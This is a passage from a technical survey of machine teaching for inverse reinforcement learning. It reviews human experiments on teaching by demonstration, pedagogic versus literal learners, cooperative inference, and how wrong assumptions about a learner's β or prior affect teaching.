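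| Random demonstrations, no tests | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Standard methods that treat all past drives alike | 31 | 54 | 102 |

With one drive per round, the teacher needed half as many demonstrations as random teaching. Choosing where to test helped a good deal early on, but saved only three rounds out of 49 at the strictest threshold. The last row shows that outdated evidence can be worse than no evidence, since a teacher who assumed that the learner had held one fixed reward throughout did worse than one who never tested the learner.

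The learner in this experiment was a behavioural cloner, although the teacher modelled it as acting noisily on a reward. The algorithm worked in this case despite the wrong model of the learner, but the experiment doesn't directly show how well the algorithm would teach a learner who infers a reward.

### Adapting to a learner with many guesses

More recent sequential teachers mostly model the learner as having a distribution over rewards. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* approximates a person's belief with a particle filter, a collection of possible rewards with a weight on each. The teacher compares each demonstration with what the person might have expected instead. For example, if a robot makes two extra moves to avoid mud, the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two moves. Rewards that satisfy this constraint keep their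 weight, and others lose weight exponentially with their distance from the constraint's boundary. As with a Boltzmann learner, no reward's weight ever drops to zero.

The teacher also tests the person and uses wrong answers to correct its model and choose the next demonstration. In a study with 204 people, those taught this way had an average regret of 0.24 when predicting the robot's behaviour in new situations, compared with 0.42 for those shown demonstrations selected in advance. Both groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks.

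A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) treats choosing demonstrations as a sequential decision problem and fits each demonstration to the learner's current belief about the reward. The method reduced the learner's loss, but the researchers had not yet compared it with other teaching methods or tested it on people.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) dropped the restriction that demonstrations follow the true policy. Some participants saw a robot behave wrongly and had to correct it. This differs from exaggeration because the participants knew the behaviour was wrong. The findings suggest that people remembered the policy better when they saw such examples and explained their reasoning, which fits earlier results from mathematics classrooms.

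Mirenzi and Admoni replace demonstrations with pairs of trajectories, one of which the teacher marks as better. A learner that chooses which pairs to ask about can expect each answer to halve its set of possible rewards at best, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher can always do at least that well, because any plane through the true reward divides the possibilities in two, and the teacher can tilt the plane slightly to keep the true reward while discarding the larger part.

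In their simulations with 10 to 30 features, a teacher with an up-to-date model of the learner needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach a fixed level of alignment, compared with 1.6 when the learner chose the questions. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, they needed about 1.1, because they spent some rounds on things the learner already knew. This fell to 0.95 when the learner opened each teacher's turn with a pair chosen to correct that teacher's model of the learner. Larian and colleagues found that comparisons narrow down the reward most when feedback is unlimited, but demonstrations narrow it down more per example when the teacher can give only a few.

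## Do people teach this way, and does it help those who watch

People who demonstrate a task have to judge by intuition which demonstration will most change the learner's belief, whereas a computer can calculate the answer. Researchers have tested whether people's intuitions agree with the calculation. They have also tested how people learn from lessons that a robot calculated.

### Showing where the goal is

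Ho and colleagues ran two experiments to test their 2016 model of showing, in which a teacher favours demonstrations that lead an observer to the right conclusion. They recruited 60 people for each experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first experiment, people moved through a small grid with three possible goals, and the researchers told them which goal held the reward. People in the Do group earned a bonus for reaching it. People in the Show group expected a bonus that depended on how well a partner who didn't know where the reward was would do after seeing their moves. One of the goals had two simple routes to it, right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also leads toward another goal, so the model predicts that a teacher will go up first.

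Everyone had three trials with each goal. For the two goals where the model predicted a preference, people in the Show group took the clearer route on 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 in the Do group. The Show group took it more often even though any route reveals the goal once the walker arrives.

The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people in the Show group swerved more, changing direction more than once. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may swerve to signal that they are heading directly for the goal, perhaps because a zigzag is the closest a grid allows to a diagonal line. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it isn't part of the model.

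### Showing which colours are safe

The second experiment used the coloured tiles that are either safe (worth 0) or dangerous (worth −2). With three colours, there were eight possible reward functions. People first practised with all eight, then crossed a grid once under each, knowing which colours were safe. Those in the Show group also knew that another person would watch them and then face a different grid, and expected that person's points to be added to their own bonus. After two exclusions, each group had 29 people.

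People in the Do group took efficient routes. Those in the Show group went through several safe colours and stayed on them when plain white tiles would have served as well. They also looped where two safe colours met. The averages for both experiments were:

| Measure | Do group | Show group |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer routes to the goal, out of 3 | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| Swerving routes to the third goal, out of 3 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
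| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All these differences were statistically significant. (The printed test statistic for the last one is too small to fit the averages and their standard errors, but the difference is significant either way.)

The two groups won the same number of points. This was easy because teachers could wander over safe tiles without losing points. The experiment therefore shows that people will inform an observer when doing so takes only extra time, but not how much reward they would give up to do it.

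### Teaching or just wandering

A reviewer of Ho and colleagues' first submission asked whether people in the Show group might have acted more randomly, which would also increase the variety of tiles and the number of returns. The equal scores are evidence against this, since a random walker would have stepped on dangerous tiles more often.

In the published paper, Ho and colleagues also compared how well two models fit the behaviour. An ordinary Boltzmann demonstrator fit the Do group better, and the showing model fit the Show group better, even though the Boltzmann model could have accounted for extra randomness with a low β. But the showing model has more adjustable parameters, and the median likelihood they used to measure fit does not correct for this.

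A later version of the model allowed a stricter test. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, describe a teacher who plans in the observer's beliefs as well as in the physical world. At each step, the teacher receives

R(s,a) + κ (b′(θ*) − b(θ*)),

where b(θ*) and b′(θ*) are the observer's probabilities for the true reward before and after the step, and κ sets how much the teacher cares about informing. Without discounting, the second term adds up to κ times the total gain in belief. In the field with two possible goal corners, for example, one round trip cost the teacher 2 and raised the learner's confidence from 93% to 96%. A teacher of this kind should make that trip only if κ is above about 67. The model assumes that the teacher knows exactly how each move changes the observer's belief, which, as Ho and colleagues point out, is rarely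 true of real teachers.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to each person's demonstrations in the coloured-tile task. The model includes the ordinary planner as a special case and adds three parameters. Even if those parameters captured nothing real, they would raise the likelihood-ratio statistic by about 3 per person. The average was 3.47 in the Do group and 13.50 in the Show group. This is strong evidence that the Show group was not just acting more randomly, because the ordinary planner could already be as random as the data required.

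The teachers' behaviour is weaker evidence that they were modelling an observer's beliefs, because a teacher could produce much of it with a simple rule, such as "step on every safe colour and no others". Ho and colleagues didn't compare their model with a rule like that.

### Taking risks to inform

Another experiment in *Communication in Action* comes closer to testing what teachers assume about observers. It used 80 new participants and was about how the world works rather than what is rewarding. Strong green tiles made the walker jump over the next tile three times in four, and weak ones did so one time in four. The penalty was 10 points for landing on a red tile and 1 point for each step. People in the Show group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell afterwards if the tiles were strong or weak.

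Any jump gives the observer some evidence, because a successful jump is three times as likely with strong tiles. Trying to jump over a red tile gives more, because the choice itself suggests that the walker expected to clear it. A teacher who thought observers only count successes and failures would have no reason to take that extra risk. People in the Show group jumped more often than those in the Do group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high.

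This is the best evidence so far that people tailor demonstrations to an observer who reasons about intentions. It also shows that people will give up a few points to do so. With strong tiles, jumping at a red tile loses 2.5 points on average, while the partner's answer changes the teacher's score by 100, so the attempt is worthwhile if it makes a correct answer just 2.5 percentage points more likely.

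The model of a teacher who plans actions for their effect on the observer's beliefs explained the Do group significantly better than the ordinary planner did, although it was expected to do no better. The improvement was still much smaller than in the Show group, about 4.5 per person compared with 32.

### What a standard learner gains from showing

The 2016 experiments had no human learners. Instead, Ho and colleagues gave the coloured-tile demonstrations to maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that searches for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The algorithm does not account for teaching, and it can infer any weight on a continuous scale instead of choosing among eight rewards. Its weights were closer to the true ones when it learned from the Show group than from the Do group. The same was true of demonstrations from the two models.

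This suggests that a teacher can help a learner whose method differs from the one the model of showing assumes. But Ho and colleagues capped the algorithm's colour weights at zero, which protected it from its most likely mistake. A literal learner who sees someone circling on orange tiles should conclude that orange is pleasant, and should become more convinced with every circle, like the learner who saw only garden walks. With the cap, it can conclude at most that orange is harmless, which is true.

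The comparison also measured only the distance between learned and true weights, which can be a poor guide to regret. A reviewer suggested reporting the reward an agent would collect by acting on the learned weights, but the published paper doesn't include this.

In *Communication in Action*, a simulated Bayesian learner that took the demonstrations literally also learned more from the Show group. It chose among the eight possible rewards, none of which makes a colour attractive, so it had the same protection.

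### People watching people

In the 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed all 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile task to new participants. Each person watched one demonstration, judged whether each of the three colours was safe, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers told half of the observers that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Each demonstration had four observers, two from each half, for a total of 1,856.

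Demonstrations from the Show group raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of 1.5. Telling observers that they were being taught raised the odds by a factor of 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, these effects would raise accuracy to 82% and 77%, respectively. Each also raised confidence by 3 to 4 points. The two effects appeared to be independent, so showing helped observers whether or not they knew they were being taught.

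In the task with jumping tiles, 320 people judged whether the tiles were strong or weak. Demonstrations from the Show group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Telling observers about the demonstrator's intentions made no difference, and neither factor affected confidence. Ho and colleagues suggest that observers had less room to benefit from the information because there were only two possible answers, rather than the eight possible rewards in the earlier task. Their simulations also predicted this result.

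The evidence that showing helps people is therefore good for these two tasks, but narrower than one would expect from the number of papers. The 2016 colour experiment, the 2018 observer study and much of *Communication in Action* all use demonstrations from the same 58 people crossing one small grid. Only the jumping-tile experiment used new demonstrators and a new task.

Studies of young children suggest that recognizing a demonstration as teaching can matter more than it did for these adults. In an experiment by Butler and Markman that Ho and colleagues reanalyzed, an adult put a block down on some paper clips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds spent longer trying to pick up clips with similar blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this". If the adult placed the block there without addressing them, the children spent no longer trying than if the adult seemed to have dropped it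 by accident. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern. Ho and colleagues' model reproduces the results for four-year-olds over a range of settings, but they knew those results when they built it.

*Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by language in a cooperative game where teacher and learner might not perceive the same things. Differences in perception hindered teaching by language more, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

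### A car that explains itself by driving

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, reversed the roles by having a simulated self-driving car teach people how it weighs factors such as distance from other cars, changes of speed and progress toward its goal. The car always drove optimally, so it could teach only by choosing which situations to show, out of 21,216 possible arrangements of a three-lane road with one other car. It chose up to ten, one at a time, to raise the probability that a model of the person assigned to the true weights.

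The researchers compared several models of how people learn. In the exact model, the learner eliminates every reward under which the car's path isn't the best. The other models tolerate some difference between the path the person sees and the best path for a candidate reward. They measure this difference by how much reward the observed path loses, by how far apart the two paths are on the road, or by whether the paths follow different strategies, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it. The learner then either rejects rewards for which the difference exceeds a threshold or lowers a reward's probability as the difference grows.

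Lowering the probability according to lost reward gives the maximum-entropy learner, except that Huang and colleagues left out the normalizing sum Z(θ) after finding that including it gave very similar results. Without Z(θ), the best path for the true reward can never lower the learner's belief in that reward, whereas the optimal walk past the puddle and the gravel did.

The study recruited 191 people online, of whom 161 passed an attention check. After watching the car, they predicted which of four paths it would take in each of six new situations. The score for each answer was the person's confidence, from 1 to 7, made negative if the answer was wrong. People did best when the car used physical distance between paths and worst when it used lost reward, but the effect of the measure was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Whether the model used a threshold or gradual changes made no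 significant difference.

The best version, which combined physical distance with a threshold, did significantly better than exact elimination (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues chose it from five versions after seeing the scores, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Exact elimination showed people only one example, because one situation was enough to eliminate every wrong reward in the model.

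These results are evidence against the maximum-entropy learner as a model of people, but they don't rule it out, because the researchers never fitted β to human judgments. They tried powers of ten and chose the value that led the car to show the largest number of distinct examples, as long as the examples after the first also raised the model's belief enough. People might have learned more from a car that used a different β.

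### When a good example misleads

In a follow-up with 33 recruits, the car drove optimally in eight randomly chosen situations. People taught with the best learner model scored higher than this group, but not significantly (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues traced the problem to how people generalize. If people saw the car merge behind another car but never ahead of one, they tended to assume it always merged behind. They then did worse on the missing strategy than if they had seen no merging at all.

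A learner who infers weights shouldn't behave this way, because it would work out when merging ahead becomes worthwhile without having to see it. People may instead have been copying what they saw, or first deciding which strategy the car prefers.

The researchers therefore changed the algorithm to show every strategy at least once, and recruited 63 more people. Teaching with both the best learner model and full coverage beat the random lesson, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and wouldn't be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Random examples of every strategy didn't significantly beat the random lesson (p = 0.159). The separate test of coverage is harder to interpret, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.07 but its F statistic implies about 0.18. The correlation that prompted the change was much stronger (r = 0.83). Scores on a strategy rose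 with the number of examples of it, counting examples of only the opposite strategy as negative.

### The most informative demonstrations

SCOT, the set-cover method, picks the few demonstrations that eliminate the most rewards. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested how well such demonstrations work on people. Its two studies had 162 participants and three grid tasks. In one task, a robot delivers a package and avoids mud unless the detour is too long. Plain shapes and colours stood in for things like mud so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. After watching the robot, people had to produce its best path in six new grids.

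In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per task. Those who saw low-information demonstrations, which left many rewards possible, produced the best path 67% of the time, compared with 65% for medium information and 61% for SCOT's selection. The differences weren't significant, but they were in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people learned by elimination. People also rated SCOT's demonstrations as the least informative.

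A learner who assumes a noisy demonstrator would have trouble with these demonstrations too. The tightest constraints come from choices between two paths that are almost equally good. Suppose the penalty for mud is 3, and the robot avoids it by taking two extra steps, each with a penalty of 1. A learner who eliminates rewards infers that the mud penalty is at least 2, which rules out 1.9. But a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 expects the detour with probability 0.73 if the penalty is 3 and 0.48 if it is 1.9, so if it starts with even odds between the two, it ends up only 61% confident that the penalty is 3. The experiment's results are what we would expect if people learned this way, but they don't show that people do.

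The other 108 people saw five demonstrations per task. The researchers expected people to learn best when the demonstrations went from easy to hard, but this order did no better overall than the reverse order or a set of only hard demonstrations. On the hardest tests, people who saw only hard demonstrations got 46% correct, compared with 34% for those who saw the easy-to-hard order. Simpler pictures with clearer patterns helped only on the hardest tests, where they raised the score from 31% to 45%.

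The measure of information predicted which tests people would find difficult. Across both studies, people were right 89% of the time when many rewards would have produced the robot's path, 68% at the middle level and 36% when few would have. So the measure predicted well how precisely people had to understand the reward, but it didn't predict what they would learn from a demonstration.

### What the learner expected to see

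One likely reason is that SCOT compares the robot's path with alternatives that people don't have in mind. It changes one action and then has the robot continue optimally, which can produce a path that no single reward would make the best, such as one that avoids one patch of mud and later walks through another.

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) replaced these alternatives with paths that the person might expect. The robot samples rewards that fit what the person has seen, works out the best path for each, and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most rewards the person still considers possible. For example, after seeing the robot take two extra steps to avoid mud, a person might expect it to take four. If the penalty for mud is three times the penalty for a step, the robot should next show a case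 where it walks through the mud because the detour would add four steps.

In the user study, people taught this way did better on difficult tests but worse on easy ones, so someone who only needs to predict ordinary behaviour might be better off with simpler demonstrations. Introducing the reward's features gradually had no effect. The clearest gain in this line of work came from also testing people during the lesson, as in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*.

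People may also differ in whether they infer a reward at all. In the 2021 studies, some participants described weighing costs, and others described memorizing patterns and matching them to the new grid. Two coders independently labelled the comments and agreed on 79% of them. Most comments described something like reward inference, and more did so when people had seen five demonstrations instead of two or three. The tutorials may have encouraged this by explaining that the robot's score was a weighted sum of features.

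Narayan later found that participants who reasoned in this way predicted the robot's behaviour best. This is encouraging for methods that treat people as reward learners, but participants chose how to reason, so those who inferred rewards may have been better at such puzzles anyway. Narayan also reports that people's understanding of nuanced policies seemed to reach a limit, which several kinds of extra help had failed to raise. In the 2021 studies, no group got more than half of the hardest tests right, even though the five demonstrations contained all the information needed by a learner who eliminates rewards.

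## Learners who know they are being taught, and mistaken assumptions on either side

Unlike a literal learner, a pedagogic learner assumes that the demonstrator is trying to teach it, so it also considers what the demonstrator could have shown instead. The obvious way to teach that mud is harmless is to walk through it, so a pedagogic learner who sees the demonstrator avoid mud has more reason than a literal one to conclude that mud is harmful.

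This takes one more step of Bayesian reasoning. The pedagogic learner's likelihood is P_showing(ξ | θ) from the model of showing, which is proportional to the literal learner's belief in θ raised to the power α:

P_pedagogic(θ | ξ) = P_showing(ξ | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P_showing(ξ | θ′) P(θ′).

Suppose a walker chooses between two paths that differ only in that one is muddy. The learner gives even odds to mud being worth −1 (costly) or 0 (harmless), with β = 1 and α = 4:

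| | Dry path | Muddy path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone doing the task takes it, if mud is costly | 73% | 27% |
| The same, if mud is harmless | 50% | 50% |
| Literal learner's belief that mud is costly | 59% | 35% |
| Chance that a teacher takes it, if mud is costly | 89% | 11% |
| The same, if mud is harmless | 13% | 87% |
| Pedagogic learner's belief that mud is costly | 87% | 11% |

The probability of taking the dry path changes the most. A walker who doesn't care about mud takes that path half the time, but a teacher who wants to show that mud is harmless takes it only 13% of the time.

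People seem to reason in a similar way. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, had students teach the position of a hidden rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners. Students who knew a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners.

### When further rounds settle

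A teacher who knows that the learner is pedagogic can plan for that, the learner can allow for the new plan, and so on. Shafto and colleagues look for a fixed point, where another round would change neither the teacher's choices nor the learner's conclusions. There are usually several fixed points, and which one the rounds reach depends on how the teacher chooses examples at the start. They start with a teacher who chooses at random among examples that fit the concept.

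Whether repeated rounds lead to a useful result depends on α. In the example, the odds ratio of the first two rows is (0.731 × 0.5)/(0.269 × 0.5), which equals e. Bayes' rule rescales the entries for each path, and the teacher's rule rescales the entries for each reward, but neither changes this ratio. Each round also raises the beliefs to the power α, which raises the ratio to the same power. If α is below 1, the ratio shrinks toward 1 and the paths end up conveying nothing. If α is above 1, the ratio grows without limit. With α = 4, the learner is over 99.9% confident after either path by the second round. The ratio stays the same only if α = 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues use throughout.

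In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) analyzed this case for uniform priors and equal numbers of demonstrations and rewards. They prove that the rounds converge if each demonstration can be paired with a different reward that could have produced it. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) identifies the limit as the only table with the same odds ratios as the starting table in which every row and column sums to 1. In the mud example with α = 1, the learner ends up 62% confident after either path, compared with 59% and 65% for a literal learner, so pedagogic reasoning gains almost nothing here.

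Knowing that it is being taught helps a learner much more when it expects a perfect demonstrator, who would never walk through costly mud. After seeing a dry walk, a literal learner is only 67% confident that mud is costly. As the teacher and learner reason about each other for further rounds at α = 1, this rises to 80%, 86% and eventually 100%, because a teacher who wanted to show that mud is harmless would have used the muddy path. Yang and colleagues prove that communication can become perfect this way only if the starting table contains enough zeros to leave just one possible pairing of demonstrations and rewards. A learner with a finite β has no zeros in its table, so communication never becomes perfect at α = 1.

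### When examples become a code

Theorists of teaching call it collusion when a teacher and learner treat examples as a private code. In the muddy field example, the two dry routes have the same feature counts, so a maximum-entropy learner can't learn anything about mud from the walker's choice between them. But a teacher and learner could agree that one route means −1 and the other means −2, which would work perfectly for them but be useless to anyone who didn't know the agreement.

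A teacher and learner who reason repeatedly about each other can arrive at a code without agreeing on one first. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) apply the power α once, then repeat the rounds with α = 1 until they converge. As α grows, each demonstration comes to stand for a single reward. The rounds favour the pairing with the highest product of probabilities in the starting table, so the code isn't arbitrary. But if two pairings have nearly equal products, a tiny disagreement about the table can lead the teacher and learner to opposite codes.

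Suppose there are two demonstrations and two rewards, and the odds ratio is 1.1 in the teacher's table but 0.9 in the learner's. With α = 1, the learner assigns the true reward an average probability of 50%, which is no better than guessing, but these demonstrations hardly distinguish the rewards anyway. With α = 100, the average drops to 1.3%, because the teacher and learner each associate each demonstration almost entirely with one reward, but their associations are reversed.

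Wang and colleagues prove that, at any fixed α, small enough errors in the priors or the table do little harm. They also simulated communication with a million random tables for each setting, changing 3% of the entries for one side only. Pairs who reasoned until their rounds converged communicated better than pairs who stopped after one round, and the advantage grew with the size of the error. But most entries in these tables were close to zero, which makes the task more like ruling out hypotheses than learning from a noisy demonstrator. Both sides also always reasoned to the same depth.

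### Algorithms that expect a teacher

Working through every possible lesson is impractical in larger problems. Brown and Niekum therefore built a shortcut called Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL, or BIO-IRL. Its likelihood for a set of demonstrations D is

P(D | θ) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, θ)) · Π P(a | s, θ),

where the product is the usual Boltzmann likelihood and λ sets how strongly the learner expects a teacher. With λ = 0, the learner is literal.

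To find the gap for a candidate reward θ, the algorithm runs SCOT, a set-cover method, to generate the demonstrations a teacher of θ would give. It cuts these to the same number of demonstrations as D. It then uses angles between constraints to score how closely the constraints from D, and those from the shortened SCOT lesson, match the full set of constraints for θ. The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores. A reward therefore becomes less believable if a teacher could have conveyed it much better with the same number of demonstrations.

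Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a row of states coloured orange, white or black. The learner sees one trajectory, which is optimal under several policies, and ordinary Bayesian learning gives them the same likelihood. BIO-IRL favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and better than white. If black were best, a teacher would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right.

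Another test of BIO-IRL used a simulated table with a bin at each corner. The demonstrator moved a ball from one of 36 positions into a bin, and the reward depended on which bin. SCOT supplied demonstrations one at a time for each of 50 random reward functions, and BIO-IRL needed fewer of them than ordinary Bayesian learning to reach a good policy.

This was a favourable test, because SCOT both produced the lessons and defined what the learner expected from a teacher. With β set to 100, the learner also came close to eliminating rewards outright. The formula penalizes a lesson that is more informative than SCOT's, because it uses an absolute difference. It also doesn't truly invert the teacher's choice rule, which would require dividing each score by its total over all the lessons the teacher could have given, and that total varies with θ.

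BIO-IRL treats the lesson as an unordered set, but the order of examples can be informative too. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people teaching text patterns with examples of strings that did or didn't match. The teachers gave their examples in clusters, so a learner who treats examples as independent draws misses some of the information.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained both a tutor and a learner on a task of drawing two coloured balls from a bucket. Most of the balls were purple, and purple balls never led to a goal. The "pragmatic" learner compared the probability of the tutor's choices with that of random draws, and concluded that purple was irrelevant once the tutor's choices had been less likely five times in a row. Learners improved faster with a tutor that tried to be clear, and the best pair combined that tutor with the pragmatic learner. But any competent tutor avoids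 purple, whether or not it is teaching, so the learner's rule detects purposeful choice more than teaching. The rule also doesn't invert a model of the teacher.

### Taking a performer for a teacher

A learner often can't tell whether a person is teaching or just doing the task. In the mud example with α = 4, the average loss −log P(θ*|ξ) after one walk is:

| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
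|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Person is just doing the task | 0.66 | 0.89 |

A learner who saw nothing and stayed at even odds would have a loss of 0.69, so a pedagogic learner would do worse watching someone who isn't teaching than not watching at all.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four pairings have this ranking whenever both sides share the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

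- With a person who teaches, the pedagogic learner does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to that person.
- With a literal learner, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because teaching is meant to improve on doing.
- With a person who is just doing the task, the literal learner does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is the best response to that person.

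It follows that a literal learner with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic learner with someone who isn't teaching. The second step assumes that people who teach inform a literal learner at least as well as people behaving ordinarily, and this can fail. A teacher with α close to zero picks demonstrations almost at random, which can inform the learner less than ordinary behaviour would.

The ranking also doesn't determine which learner to build, because a designer can choose the learner but not the person. The better choice depends on how much the pedagogic learner gains with teachers, how much it loses with everyone else, and how common teachers are. The theorem allows payoffs of 10, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, from the best pairing to the worst, and the pedagogic learner would then be the better choice even if teachers were rare. In the mud example, it gains 0.17 with a teacher and loses 0.22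 otherwise, so it is the better choice only if more than 57% of people are teaching.

Milli and Dragan tested the literal and pedagogic learners on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected in the coloured-tile task, measuring how often each learner's best guess was the true reward. The literal learner did better with people who were just doing the task, as expected. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic learner did better in simulations where the teachers exactly followed the model of teaching it assumes, so the problem must be that real teachers don't follow that model.

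One explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. The model of teaching fit only 70% of them better than the model of doing did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed. The pedagogic learner was still more accurate than the literal learner in the simulation, so people must also differ from the model in other ways. Human observers of the same demonstrations did slightly better when they knew they were being taught, which suggests that pedagogic inference can work with a better model of teachers.

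Finding that better model may not be simple. A mixture of teaching and doing predicted people's moves far better than either model alone, but using it didn't make the pedagogic learner any more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring rewards. They give an example with nine observations, in which the better predictor assigns the true answers a joint probability of 0.125 and the worse one 0.148. (The paper prints an expression equal to 0.099 for the second figure, but one exponent is too high.)

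That example depends on a wrong prior, though. The better predictor matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it leads to bad inferences only because the learner starts at even odds when one answer is twice as common as the other. The worse predictor's errors happen to compensate for this. With the right prior, the better predictor also leads to better inferences. But when both models are imperfect, the better predictor can still lead to worse inferences. For instance, if a move occurs under only one reward, misjudging how often people make it hurts prediction but not inference. This may matter for the coloured tiles, where a uniform prior was correct because each person demonstrated all eight rewards.

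### Learning how a person teaches

Instead of committing to one assumption, a learner can treat the person's way of teaching as another unknown. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, have a robot keep a joint belief over the reward θ and a teaching strategy φ. After each action a, it updates by

P(θ, φ | a) ∝ P(a | θ, φ) P(θ, φ).

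In the mud example, a learner who considers the demonstrator equally likely to be teaching or just doing the task has an average loss of 0.42 when the demonstrator is teaching and 0.71 when they aren't. If half of demonstrators are teaching, this learner's average loss is 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the literal learner and 0.63 for the pedagogic one. A learner can infer little about a demonstrator's strategy from one walk, but more from several walks by the same person.

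Losey and O'Malley simulated a robot learning which screws count as short. Some people pointed out one of the longest short screws, which is informative, and others usually picked a short screw at random. A robot with a joint belief about which screws count as short and which strategy the person was using made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one strategy. Even when 90% of people used the first strategy and the robot started with equal probability on each, it performed nearly as well as a robot that was told each person's strategy.

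They then simulated demonstrators on grids of 64 squares. The demonstrators followed a Boltzmann rule with a bias toward squares with high or low immediate reward, set by a parameter φ that ranged from −1 to 1. The joint learner lost significantly less reward than learners who assumed either extreme, φ = −1 or φ = 1, for every number of features and level of noise tested. The comparison left out φ = 0, the standard Boltzmann assumption, which is correct on average for these demonstrators, so the study doesn't establish how much the joint belief improves on an ordinary literal learner.

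A teacher can be uncertain about the learner in the same way. In another of their simulations, a robot reaches for a plate or a cup and tries to show an observer which one it is reaching for. Some observers learn best from an exaggerated movement and others from a direct one. A robot that doesn't know which kind of observer it has does best to start by exaggerating slightly, which teaches both kinds reasonably well. It then adapts, and after about five movements it teaches as well as a robot that knew from the start. This speed depends on the generous assumption that the robot can see the observer's exact belief after every movement.

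### A wrong β or a wrong prior

The teacher may also be wrong about how a literal learner learns. With only one rival reward, a mistake about β needn't do much harm. For a maximum-entropy learner, the clearest demonstration is the one with the highest ratio of its probability under the true reward to its probability under the rival, and it is the same whatever β is. It also can't move the learner towards the rival. The probabilities of all demonstrations add up to 1 under each reward, so at least one demonstration is at least as likely under the true reward as under the rival, and the ratio for the clearest one is at least 1.

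A teacher who is wrong about the learner's β can show too few demonstrations or too many. Suppose mud is worth −1 and the rival hypothesis is that it is worth +1, so that each dry walk adds β to the log odds of the truth. A teacher who assumes β = 1 and wants the learner to be 99% confident shows five dry walks. If the learner's β is 0.5, those five walks leave it 92% confident, and if it is 0.1, only 62%. If it is 2, three walks would have been enough.

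The error is more serious when the teacher shows a natural mixture of walks instead of the clearest demonstration. Suppose mud is worth −1, but the learner's alternative hypothesis is now −2. A teacher who assumes β = 1 expects a typical walker to go through the mud 27% of the time, and so shows 27 muddy walks and 73 dry ones. A learner with β = 1 becomes 99.98% confident in −1. But a learner with β = 0.5 gives −1 a probability of only 7%, because it expects 27% of walks to be muddy if mud is worth −2. Showing only muddy walks would convince both learners that mud is worth −1.

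If the weights can take any value, a long lesson has to match typical behaviour, and the learner then settles on the true weights multiplied by the β the teacher assumes and divided by the learner's own β. The learner still behaves correctly if all the weights are off by the same factor. But if it already knows the penalty for a step and overestimates only the penalty for mud, it will take detours that are too long.

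If the teacher is wrong about the learner's prior, the error shifts the learner's log odds by the same amount however long the lesson is. Suppose the teacher is teaching −1 rather than +1 and assumes the learner starts at even odds, but the learner actually starts at ten to one against the truth. After five dry walks at β = 1, the learner is 94% confident in the truth instead of the 99.3% the teacher expects, and three more walks make up the difference. A teacher who can test the learner twice during the lesson can distinguish a mistake about the prior from a mistake about β, because the shortfall in log odds stays the same in the first case and grows with every walk in the second.

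A teacher who is wrong about the learner's prior can also overshoot in the wrong direction. In the garden example, the true weight is 1, and a teacher who thinks the learner's prior mean is 0 shows eight garden walks out of ten. If the prior mean is actually 2, the learner's most probable weight after this lesson is 1.63. Seven garden walks, the number closest to typical behaviour, would have made it 1.24, and six would have made it 0.90. A teacher who doesn't know in which direction the learner is biased may do better not to overshoot.

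### Features the learner can't see

No choice of β or prior helps if the reward depends on something the learner can't perceive. For example, a human driver may care whether a pedestrian looks distracted, while a car's sensors register only the pedestrian's distance. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) model this in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* with a matrix A that maps the true features to the ones the learner sees. Two policies look identical to the learner if A maps the difference between their feature counts to zero.

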